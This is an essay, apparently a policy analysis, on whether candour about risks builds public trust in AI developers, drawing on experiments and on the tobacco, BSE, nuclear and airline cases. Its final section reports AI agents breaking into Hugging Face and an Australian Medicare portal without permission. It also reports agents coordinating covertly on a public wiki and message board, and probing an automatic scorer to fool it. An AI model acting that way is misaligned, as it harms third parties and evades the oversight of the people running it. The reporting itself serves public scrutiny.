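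The way a risk is presented also affects how people respond to it. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions*, a trial with 8,998 people in the United States and Britain, found that people were more willing to take the vaccine when the researchers added the words "very low risk" to the figure and compared it with deaths in motor vehicles. Fischhoff's guide warned that such comparisons could damage a speaker's credibility. The trial may not contradict that warning, because it measured willingness and beliefs about safety rather than trust.

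A developer could apply the Oregon result by replacing "this model can make mistakes" with the share of medical questions the model gets wrong. That would probably win customers if the share were 1 per cent and lose them if it were 20 per cent. A company can have both acceptance and trust when the true error rate is lower than people feared, but otherwise it may have to choose between them.

### The nuclear power text that people trusted less

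People decide individually whether to have a vaccine, but a community decides together about a power station or a data centre. Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, studied both kinds of decision. They rewrote persuasive official texts to follow five rules for communicating evidence: inform rather than persuade, give the benefits and harms in proportion, state the uncertainties, say how good the evidence is, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance.

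In an April 2021 study, 977 British adults who had not yet had a Covid-19 vaccine read a persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service's website, that simply called the vaccines "safe and effective." Another 982 read a balanced version that included trial results and the frequency of common side effects. Participants then rated how trustworthy they found whoever had produced the text on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.16 for the persuasive text and 5.28 for the balanced one, a difference that could easily be chance. The two groups were also about equally willing to get vaccinated, so candour had no clear effect on either outcome.

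In the other study, 1,034 British adults read about plans for a new nuclear power plant. Participants rated the producers of the balanced text 4.63 for trustworthiness, against 4.35 for the producers of the persuasive text, which drew on government policy documents. Yet people who read the persuasive text were more in favour of building the plant.

Kerr and colleagues did not ask people about the plant before giving them the texts, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had won supporters or the balanced text had lost them. Either way, the practical lesson is the same for a company that needs planning permission next month. But Petersen's vague message gained nothing, perhaps because a vague message gives people no arguments for the product, while a one-sided text gives them good ones and leaves out those against it.

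In both studies, the balanced text did best with people who had started out neutral or negative, who thought it and its producers more trustworthy. In the vaccination study, the keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14 per cent of the sample, slightly preferred the persuasive text. Since more Americans now expect harm than good from AI, these results favour candour. But the researchers did not name the source of any of the texts. Readers may take an unsigned text about the drawbacks of nuclear power as honest, but may be suspicious of the same text if it carries the name of the company that will run the plant.

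### Admitting uncertainty

Developers seldom know exactly how dangerous a model is, so being candid means admitting uncertainty as well as bad news. Many scientists and officials fear that admitting uncertainty makes them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people. It measured trust in a number separately from trust in the people who produced it.

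In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Those who read about unemployment learned that an estimated 1,484,000 people were out of work. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table gives the average ratings across all three topics, on a seven-point scale.

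| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a warning in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the warning in words lowered trust by more than chance could explain. Across all four experiments combined, van der Bles and colleagues found that it reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary from person to person) and trust in the source by 0.21. The range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 and barely changed trust in the source.

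They then repeated the test on real readers. On October 15, 2019, the BBC News website showed visitors different versions of an article about unemployment, and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. Readers who saw that the rate was 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%," thought it was less certain than readers who saw no range did, but they trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern from a survey experiment in which 10,519 people read Covid-19 statistics. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source.

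These averages may hide opposite reactions. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a reanalysis of earlier American research found that between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Ihlen, Fladmoe and Steen-Johnsen (2024) list studies in which the effects differed between countries, issues and phases of a crisis.

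Developers should give a range when they report results. A developer that reports in its system card that a safeguard stopped 92 per cent of attacks, with a range from 89 to 95, will probably lose little trust. It could lose more by saying only that results "may vary", which would also give readers less information.

The Cambridge experiments dealt with facts about the past and present that someone could in principle establish, such as how many people are out of work, so their results may not apply to forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues point to a large body of research in which people dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is a forecast, and adding a range would not make it a measurement.

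A speaker can also admit too much doubt. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The old page said clearly that there was no link. The new one, quoted in CIDRAP's *Words matter*, said that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. In a study of 2,989 American adults, researchers showed some people the old version, some the new version, and the rest neither. They published the results in *Science* as *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026).

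The new version's admission of doubt made readers see vaccines as riskier and reduced their willingness to have them. It also tended to lower their trust in the agency. One of the researchers, Lau Lilleholt Harpviken, explained in the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree creates doubt "out of proportion to the evidence." He and his colleagues do not object to openness about real uncertainty.

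The new CDC page sounded candid but wasn't, because it misdescribed what scientists knew. An AI company would make the same mistake if it described a well-understood fault as a mystery, or a remote danger as an open question. Researchers disagree so widely about the risk of extinction that nobody can say how much emphasis on it would be out of proportion.

### Breaking the bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before anyone else can. *Early COVID-19 Government Communication* summarises two experiments on it. In mock criminal trials, revealing the information first helped the party that revealed it. In a study of organisations, those that disclosed their own bad news were rated more credible. Credibility is close to trust in the speaker, but the result does not show whether people would also be more willing to buy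 from the organisation.

Admitting a fault is better for a company than having somebody else reveal it, but not necessarily better than a secret that stays secret. Suppose a developer would lose *d* points of public trust by announcing a fault, and a larger amount, *e*, if a journalist exposed it. If the probability of exposure is *q*, a silent developer loses *qe* points on average, so announcing the fault loses less trust only when *q* is greater than *d*/*e*. For example, if the developer would lose four points by announcing the fault and ten through exposure, announcing it loses less trust on average when the chance of exposure is above 40 per cent.

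An attack on another company, like the one on Hugging Face, is almost certain to become public. A failed test on an unreleased model may have a 5 per cent chance of becoming public, and a company that cared only about its reputation would stay silent about it. The desire for trust therefore gives a developer the least reason to be candid about information that nobody else can discover. Giving evaluators a right to publish and employees a right to warn would strengthen that reason, because both increase *q*, the chance that the information comes out.

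Few of these experiments involve a company talking about its own products. *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust* tested food brands. Participants who saw a brand volunteer a drawback of one product trusted another of its products more than did participants who saw the brand praise itself or who saw no earlier product. They also seemed more willing to buy that other product than those who saw the self-praise, but this difference disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

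Candour by a seller can raise trust, though its effect on sales is doubtful. Candour helped less when the drawback was unexpected. Shoppers half expect a snack to contain too much sugar, but few would expect an AI developer to announce that its chatbot had broken into another company.

### Why one scandal outweighs many good reports

Paul Slovic, whose research on dread supports Baker's side, also studied distrust. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, he argued that the public's conflicts with risk managers are a side effect of participatory democracy, not a result of ignorance or irrationality. In his view, technological and social changes had amplified these conflicts in ways that systematically destroy trust.

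In 1993 he published evidence for what he called the asymmetry principle, that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He described good and bad events at a nuclear power plant and asked people how much each would change their trust. People said the bad events would change it much more. Because they were predicting their own reactions, the study did not record any actual loss of trust.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They also examined how existing beliefs affect trust, since bad news may influence people more if they already expect it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, about the nuclear industry and the food supply, in which people's reactions depended both on whether the news was good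 or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. A company that people already trust may therefore be more likely to survive a scandal than one they distrust.

It can be rational to lose trust faster than one gains it. Suppose half of all companies never lie, while the other half lie in one statement out of ten. If a customer checks one statement and finds it true, the chance that she is dealing with an honest company rises from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent, because most of a dishonest company's statements are also true. Ten true statements raise the chance to 74 per cent, but a single lie reduces it to zero.

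When an AI company publishes a failed test, people learn both that the company told the truth and that its model failed. If the failure affects their trust more than the honesty does, a candid company could end up less trusted than one that kept quiet. Petersen found the opposite, but the health authorities in his experiments had not made the vaccines, so they could get credit for honesty without being blamed for the side effects. An AI developer is responsible for both the announcement and the model.

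### Trust in the right companies

More trust benefits the company, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, that society should want people to trust those who deserve it and no one else, rather than to trust more in general. People who trust a swindler, for example, would be better off trusting him less.

To decide whether to trust a speaker, people have to judge whether that speaker is honest, competent and reliable on the matter at hand. A person may trust a dentist with their teeth but not with their savings. O'Neill doubts that publishing more information is enough. In her view, deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and a large volume of published documents may still contain deception. People need information they can understand, check and ask questions about.

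Some evidence from the pandemic supports her point about understanding. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand and about 61 per cent felt key information was missing. People who already dislike a vaccine may look for someone to blame, so these answers do not prove that clearer messages would have changed their minds.

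By O'Neill's standard, the result about food brands is worrying. People trusted a second product more after the brand had admitted a fault in the first, although the admission gave them no information about the second. A developer could exploit this by admitting small faults to seem open and then hiding a large one. Admitting a problem also does not guarantee good behaviour afterwards, since the advisers in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore's study exaggerated more once they had admitted a conflict of interest.

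A better experiment would show people reports from two companies, one that had disclosed everything important and one that had left out its worst result. Some participants would also see an independent assessor's findings. Researchers could then count how many people in each group trusted the right company. A message that raised trust in both companies equally would count as a failure.

### What does not carry over to AI companies

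None of these experiments tested an AI developer's disclosure of its own failed test, incident or worrying result. Anyone who claims that candour builds or destroys trust in AI companies is therefore extrapolating from experiments on other speakers, most of whom were not selling anything.

The profit motive matters most, because it lets people see a developer's warning as advertising. People are unlikely to suspect a health authority of mentioning blood clots to make a vaccine sound impressive. But when Anthropic announced that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking, Altman accused it of marketing through fear. An admission that a model hides its own mistakes is harder to dismiss as advertising, so the vaccine results may apply better to embarrassing faults like this than to dangerous capabilities.

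Developers also begin with less trust. The BBC's readers gave the statisticians an average of 5.28 out of seven for trustworthiness, while most young Americans distrust the leading AI executives. It is unclear whether candour would raise or lower trust that starts this low. Kerr's sceptics responded well to balance, but they were sceptical about the topic and did not know who was speaking. Someone who already thinks Anthropic is dishonest may see a frank admission as another trick.

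People can also do more with a warning about a vaccine than with one about AI. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual medical decision that requires informed consent. Nobody can opt out of frontier models in that way, so a company that is candid about the risks but keeps building may strike people as honest and still make them angry. Jon Ossoff's joke about bunkers relied on roughly this reaction.

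The health authorities also had data from clinical trials, with thousands of patients and a count of each side effect. Developers can offer comparable figures for a safeguard or an error rate, but not for catastrophe. The experiments give developers reasonable grounds to expect that reporting a numerical test result with an honest range will not reduce trust much. The experiments provide much less support for Amodei's "no worse" when the subject is mass unemployment or human extinction.

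A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could take a real fault reported in a system card and divide people into four groups. One would read about the fault in the developer's own words, another would read about it as a journalist's discovery, a third would read only a general assurance that the company tests its models carefully, and a fourth would read nothing about testing. Everyone would say how much they trusted the company, whether they would use the model, and whether they would accept a data centre nearby. A month later, the researchers would tell half of each group that the fault had hurt someone and ask the same questions again.

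## What happened when other industries reassured the public or told it the truth

Experiments on trust usually end within weeks, but an industry's history can show what happened to a message over decades. This evidence is harder to interpret, because we can't observe what would have happened if cigarette companies had been more candid in the 1950s. It also makes concealment look riskier than it is, since courts and inquiries examine only the secrets that came out.

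### Tobacco and the "Frank Statement"

American doctors had been publishing evidence against cigarettes since 1939, when two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer. By the end of 1953 the popular press was reporting it too. On December 14 the heads of nearly all the big cigarette manufacturers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, and the next day they consulted the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*. A memo the firm wrote on December 24, quoted in PBS's *A Council of War*, referred to "a serious problem of public relations."

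The memo listed questions that might help the industry. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes several, including why lung cancer had risen most among men when smoking had grown most among women, and how much long-lived public leaders smoked. The first was a reasonable scientific question, but the firm was looking for doubts that would help its clients, whatever the answers were.

John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, persuaded tobacco executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. They set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with $1.2 million for its first year and 23 Hill & Knowlton employees to support it. On January 4, 1954, they announced the committee in "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," a full-page advertisement that ran in more than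 400 newspapers and was aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *TIRC Announced*. In it, the companies said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to support impartial research.

The companies later argued in court that these pledges were not false when they made them. That defence is possible for January 1954, when some independent scientists still had doubts, but it weakened as the evidence grew. In 1963 the chief lawyer of Brown & Williamson, one of the manufacturers, wrote privately that the company was selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

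Internal documents showed that what tobacco companies said differed from what they knew. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, the first research based on such documents appeared in 1995. The paper also describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, which showed that the industry knew its voluntary marketing agreements were ineffective. The companies promoted them anyway to prevent binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

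In a 1,682-page opinion in August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler found the major American tobacco companies liable for civil racketeering. CNNMoney (2006) reported that she traced the conspiracy to the Plaza Hotel meeting. An appeals court upheld most of her decision in 2009 but sent four issues back to her, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al*. She had ordered the companies to publish corrections in newspapers and on television. The American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry* reports that these ran in 2017 and 2018, more than 60 years after the "Frank Statement."

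Reassuring the public worked for tobacco companies for about four decades, though people often cite tobacco to show that reassurance fails. After they were exposed, the companies agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, but they stayed in business and kept making profits. The smokers who had believed them suffered much more, and many died before the companies' internal documents came out. The tobacco case therefore strongly supports a duty to disclose, but it does little to show that disclosure is always in a company's interest.

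### Mad cow disease

In 1986 British vets identified a new and fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), which newspapers called mad cow disease. Officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had never been known to infect people, but some were less sure. Nick Brown, a Labour agriculture minister, later criticised the Conservative government his party had defeated. He told the House of Commons that its ministers had known since February 24, 1988, of civil servants' concerns about a possible link to human health, and that nobody had shared those concerns with the public (Hansard (2001)).

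In 1989 the government banned the cattle organs most likely to carry BSE, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. It also kept saying that beef was safe. In May 1990 scientists reported a similar disease in a domestic cat, which suggested that BSE might infect other species. Days later John Gummer, then the agriculture minister, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras.

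On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form of the disease has killed about 180 people in Britain.

The next government asked Lord Phillips, a senior judge, to find out what had gone wrong. The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that officials had not concealed the growing scientific evidence against the comparison with scrapie, but had not told the public that they had come to think human infection more likely. Some of their statements also left out that beef was safe only if everyone followed the precautions. The public got the impression that BSE could not infect people, and felt betrayed in 1996.

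Phillips did not find that the government had lied. Officials believed the risk was remote and feared that an alarmist reaction would do needless damage. The Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* reported that they also wanted to protect beef exports. It also reported that the inquiry described their approach as "sedation" and judged the reassurance campaign a mistake.

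This was not lying by Sissela Bok's definition, because the speakers believed what they said. But it failed the test of honest reassurance, which is that the message should change if the worry becomes more justified. The infected cat was a reason to change the message, but the minister used a hamburger to repeat the reassurance. An official could have said that the risk seemed remote, that scientists were not certain, and that safety depended on slaughterhouses removing the dangerous organs. All of this was true in 1990, and the 1996 announcement would not have contradicted it.

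Reassurance may also have made the hazard worse. The inquiry found that the people who had to carry out and enforce the precautions had not been told that BSE might threaten human life. A slaughterhouse worker who thinks removing the spinal cord is a formality will probably take less care over it.

The officials had reason to fear a panic. If BSE had never infected anyone, a frightening announcement in 1988 would have ruined farmers for nothing, and an inquiry might have blamed the government for that. But causing panic and promising safety were not their only choices. Phillips made 167 recommendations, and Just Food reports that Britain responded to the crisis by creating the Food Standards Agency to give the independent advice that had been missing.

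### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best historical case for Gavin Baker's side. For each unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times more people than nuclear power has, mainly through air pollution, even counting the deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima. In 2013 the climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths by replacing fossil fuels. Yet people in Paul Slovic's early studies rated nuclear power among the most frightening technologies.

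That fear has probably caused deaths. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. Japan shut down its reactors too, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that people then used less heating, which led to at least 1,280 extra deaths in the country's largest cities between 2011 and 2014. Both figures come from statistical models rather than death certificates, but they are far higher than the one death the Japanese government has attributed to radiation from the accident.

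Baker can reasonably say that a more accurate public view of the hazard would have saved many of these people. It is less clear that cheerful communication could have produced that view, because the nuclear authorities tried reassurance and it damaged their credibility. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published a study estimating that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. When it updated the study for larger reactors in the mid-1960s, the draft results were much worse, and indicated that an accident might contaminate an area the size of Pennsylvania. The commission did not publish them, and they came out only in 1973, after critics threatened to sue.

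Kayser-Bril's claim that the nuclear industry "always minimized the risk" fits the suppressed update but not the commission's first study, which described a catastrophe in detail.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. The state's lieutenant governor first told reporters that everything was under control, relying on what the company that ran the plant had told his office. Later that day he said the situation was more complex than the company had led officials to believe. The average radiation dose to people living nearby was smaller than that from a chest X-ray, and a presidential commission concluded that the accident's main effect on health was mental stress. Residents feared more radiation than they received, but they had good reason to doubt the company.

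Soviet secrecy made the Chernobyl accident more harmful. The reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, but the authorities said nothing to the wider public until the evening of April 28, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Children in the affected regions kept drinking milk contaminated with radioactive iodine, and thousands later developed thyroid cancer. Most survived, but a prompt warning about milk would have prevented many cases.

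Fear was also only one reason for the industry's decline. American utilities began cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because construction costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. Public fear therefore can't be blamed for every death from burning coal instead of uranium.

Defenders of nuclear power can now cite more than half a century of accident and health records to show that people overestimate its dangers. Frontier AI developers have no such record for their newest models. They may eventually show that public fear of AI was excessive, but the nuclear case is not evidence that it is excessive now.

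### Airlines and accident reports

Fortune based its advice about the word "safety" on the history of airline advertising. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, explains that by the 1930s airlines were following unwritten rules against pictures that might remind people of a crash, so their advertisements avoided mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work.

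In *Commercial pacification*, the historian Richard Popp describes how American advertisers from the 1920s to the 1970s treated the fear of flying as "a marketing problem." Their belief that the fear was feminine and a symptom of an underdeveloped mind shaped their campaigns. But flying in the 1930s was far more dangerous than it is today, so nervous passengers of either sex may have been reacting to news of a real danger.

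Pan Am ignored the taboo against advertising security in the 1980s, when terrorists were threatening transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its aircraft over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. An aviation security expert cited by Gioino believes the disaster finally convinced the industry to give up the word "safe." Gioino concludes that companies do worse by raising a fear about themselves than by saying nothing.

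Pan Am's example supports a different conclusion at least as well. In 1992 an American jury found that the airline had committed wilful misconduct in its security before the bombing. If the jury was right, Pan Am's fault was promising passengers protection it was not providing, rather than being too frank about danger.

Airlines can also leave safety out of their advertisements because others tell the public about it. American law has made the government responsible for investigating air accidents since the 1920s. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, now does this work and publishes its findings, even when they embarrass an airline or manufacturer. Pilots and mechanics can report dangerous mistakes, including their own, to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and lets others study the reports.

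Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of this record, but investigators often identified what needed improving. Passengers have good reason to trust even airlines that never mention safety, because an airline cannot decide whether the public learns the cause of a crash.

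The system works less well before an accident, when investigators depend on what the manufacturer discloses. Boeing added software to its 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically, but left it out of the pilots' manuals. The software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Telling the pilots about it might have made a difference. After the second crash, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

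If Amodei follows Fortune's advice, the public will need someone outside Anthropic to investigate the company's failures and publish the results. An AI investigator would sometimes have to withhold more than an aviation investigator does, because a full account of how a model helped someone make a weapon could help others make one. If AI companies copied airlines' silence about crashes in advertisements but not the outside investigations, the public would know less about AI accidents than it knows about plane crashes.

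### When reassurance pays

A company that cares only about its reputation might reassure people about a hazard it has not ruled out if it thinks they are unlikely to discover that the reassurance was misleading. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reassurance gains the company 5 points of public trust now but that discovery would lose it 40. The loss is larger because trust is easier to destroy than to create. If the probability of discovery is *q*, the expected change in trust is 5 − 40*q*, so reassurance raises expected trust only when *q* is below 5/40, or 12.5 per cent.

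A company has to estimate *q*, and can easily get it wrong. The British officials thought BSE was very unlikely to infect people, so they would also have thought their reassurance very unlikely to be exposed as false. If they had put that chance at 2 per cent, reassurance would have seemed to gain 4.2 points on average. If the true figure was 20 per cent, it would have lost 3 points on average. People who are honest but overconfident can therefore make the same decision as cynics.

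The calculation also leaves out time. Executives may care less about a loss that will fall on their successors. If they discount future losses by 6 per cent a year, a loss of 40 points in 40 years counts as only 3.9 points today. That is less than the 5 points they gain immediately, so they still come out ahead by reassuring the public, even if exposure is certain. Roughly 40 years passed between the "Frank Statement" and the exposure of the tobacco companies' documents, and by then the executives who had met at the Plaza Hotel had left their jobs.

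Candour may also bring a later gain that this calculation leaves out. Suppose a company that admitted the hazard now would gain 3 points in future because people remembered its honesty. Reassurance would then have to gain more than 3 points on average to be the better choice, so the break-even chance of exposure would fall from 12.5 to 5 per cent.

The calculation includes what the company loses if smokers discover the truth, but it leaves out what smokers lose if they get cancer, which is the most serious omission. It also leaves out the company's duty to warn them, which does not depend on how likely they are to discover the truth.

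### How the AI case differs

When the tobacco executives met in 1953, smokers were already dying and researchers could count the deaths. AI developers can also count some hazards, such as how often a safeguard fails or a model attacks a computer it was not supposed to access. A company that hid those results would be repeating what the tobacco companies did.

Human extinction from AI is a forecast, so a company's files could show what its executives believed and how sure they were, but not that they knew it would happen. BSE is a closer comparison, because the experts faced a new hazard with little evidence and their best guess was wrong. But Britain was able to hold an inquiry and create a better food agency afterwards. If the worst forecasts about AI are right, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake, and calculations about future trust will be useless.

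AI developers are also raising the alarm themselves, whereas the tobacco companies denied the danger. Kayser-Bril speculates that AI executives might have agreed on this strategy at a secret meeting in the spring of 2023, as the tobacco executives had agreed on theirs, but he thinks it more likely that they simply noticed how well the story worked. He offers no document to support either explanation. A company that warns of extinction might be most embarrassed by an internal message showing that its leaders did not believe the warning.

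Warning about one danger does not stop a company from playing down another. Kayser-Bril notes that in a March 2026 court case over whether Meta's and YouTube's products were addictive, experts for the companies argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies, much as tobacco companies used to. The British government took precautions against BSE while telling people that beef was safe. A frontier developer could likewise warn that some future model might end civilisation and assure customers that its current one is safe. Customers could not tell from the warning whether the company had left a failed test out of the assurance.

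## What developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, and when

How companies handled their own bad news is better evidence about the four positions than anything their executives said in interviews. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all admitted that their AI agents had entered, or tried to enter, outside computer systems without permission. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Many of these cases happened while a company was testing or training a model, and sometimes nobody outside the company had noticed.

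| Company and target | When it happened, and when the company knew | Whom the company told | What came before the disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: DseWiki, a German website | Began in May; officials reportedly knew for weeks before September | The public on September 5; the European Commission by September 7 | Outside researchers found the activity, and Reuters reported it on September 4 |
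| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal, Australia | June 19; OpenAI had documented it by August 12 | The agency that runs the portal, on September 10 | OpenAI's own review of past activity; the prime minister told the public on September 23 |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 8 to 13; OpenAI found evidence on July 20 | The public on July 21 | Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 |
| Anthropic: three organisations, later a fourth | Evaluations going back to April | The public on July 30, and again in September | OpenAI's admission nine days before the first announcement |
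| Meta: real systems reached in testing | Before the model's release | The public in August | OpenAI's and Anthropic's admissions |
| Google | By September | The press in September | A Wall Street Journal report |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack a day after finding evidence of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the dates from OpenAI's technical report. The main attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and 13. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off at OpenAI on July 19, and by July 21 the company had told the public that its agents were responsible.

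Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, says instead that Hugging Face informed OpenAI "weeks later." That can't be right, because OpenAI made its announcement eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI quickly disclosed its models' role in the breach, but it would have struggled to keep that secret. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The quick announcement is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose as quickly when nobody is investigating.

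In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) described an incident "involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Anyone who thinks the industry's warnings are advertising could fairly quote that passage. But OpenAI also said its new controls would slow its research, and its later report was much less flattering to the company.

That report came out on August 26. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes what the company had missed. In May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents going online without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged the message board, and on-call staff decided to let the evaluation continue. Outsiders could hardly have discovered that decision, so publishing it was candid. It might have come out eventually, though, because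 Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that week.

OpenAI also gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions. The groups corrected part of the company's first explanation. In July OpenAI had said the agents were looking for the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

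This was a real check on OpenAI's account, but OpenAI had asked the reviewers to examine only July 7 to 13, so they did not check its statements about the May and June warnings. Forlini also noticed that OpenAI left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents.

### The German wiki

From May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, to swap tips on cheating in tests. Reuters revealed this in a report that NDTV carried as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*. In late August, two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents while searching the internet for unauthorised activity. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks.

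Before publication, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. If the sources were right, the company could have said what it already knew about the wiki without seeing the report. A day after the story appeared, OpenAI acknowledged the activity and said its disclosure practices "need to expand," according to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*. It did not say when it had found out about the activity.

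According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. This explanation has some merit, since DseWiki accepts edits from its users. But OpenAI's agents had also used a message board to plan the attack on Hugging Face, so the wiki activity was relevant to anyone trying to judge whether that attack was an isolated event.

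*OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer. OpenAI did send a report on the wiki to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

Unnamed employees also told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet, and four people said legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claims about its legal team false, but the published denials did not address the claim about executives. The sources are anonymous and may have grievances, so the accusation remains unproven.

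According to CNA, OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion at RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after other people had reported it publicly.

If executives did decide to stay silent about the wiki, they badly underestimated how likely they were to be found out, since the agents had left thousands of edits on a public website.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's intrusion into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it on November 23. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline.

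On June 19, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal without permission and retrieved non-public data. By August 12 OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening.

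OpenAI told the agency about the intrusion 83 days after it happened, but may not have known about it for up to 54 of those days. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A preliminary warning would have let the agency shut the portal a month earlier. While the portal stayed open, someone with worse intentions could have used the same flaw.

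The wording of the email was also a problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* quotes its opening, in which OpenAI notified the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review." The email went on to explain that an OpenAI model had used the flaw, but someone reading quickly could have missed that the company's own model had broken in and taken the email for a routine bug report from a helpful company. OpenAI may not have written anything false, but it mentioned the agency's mistake before its own.

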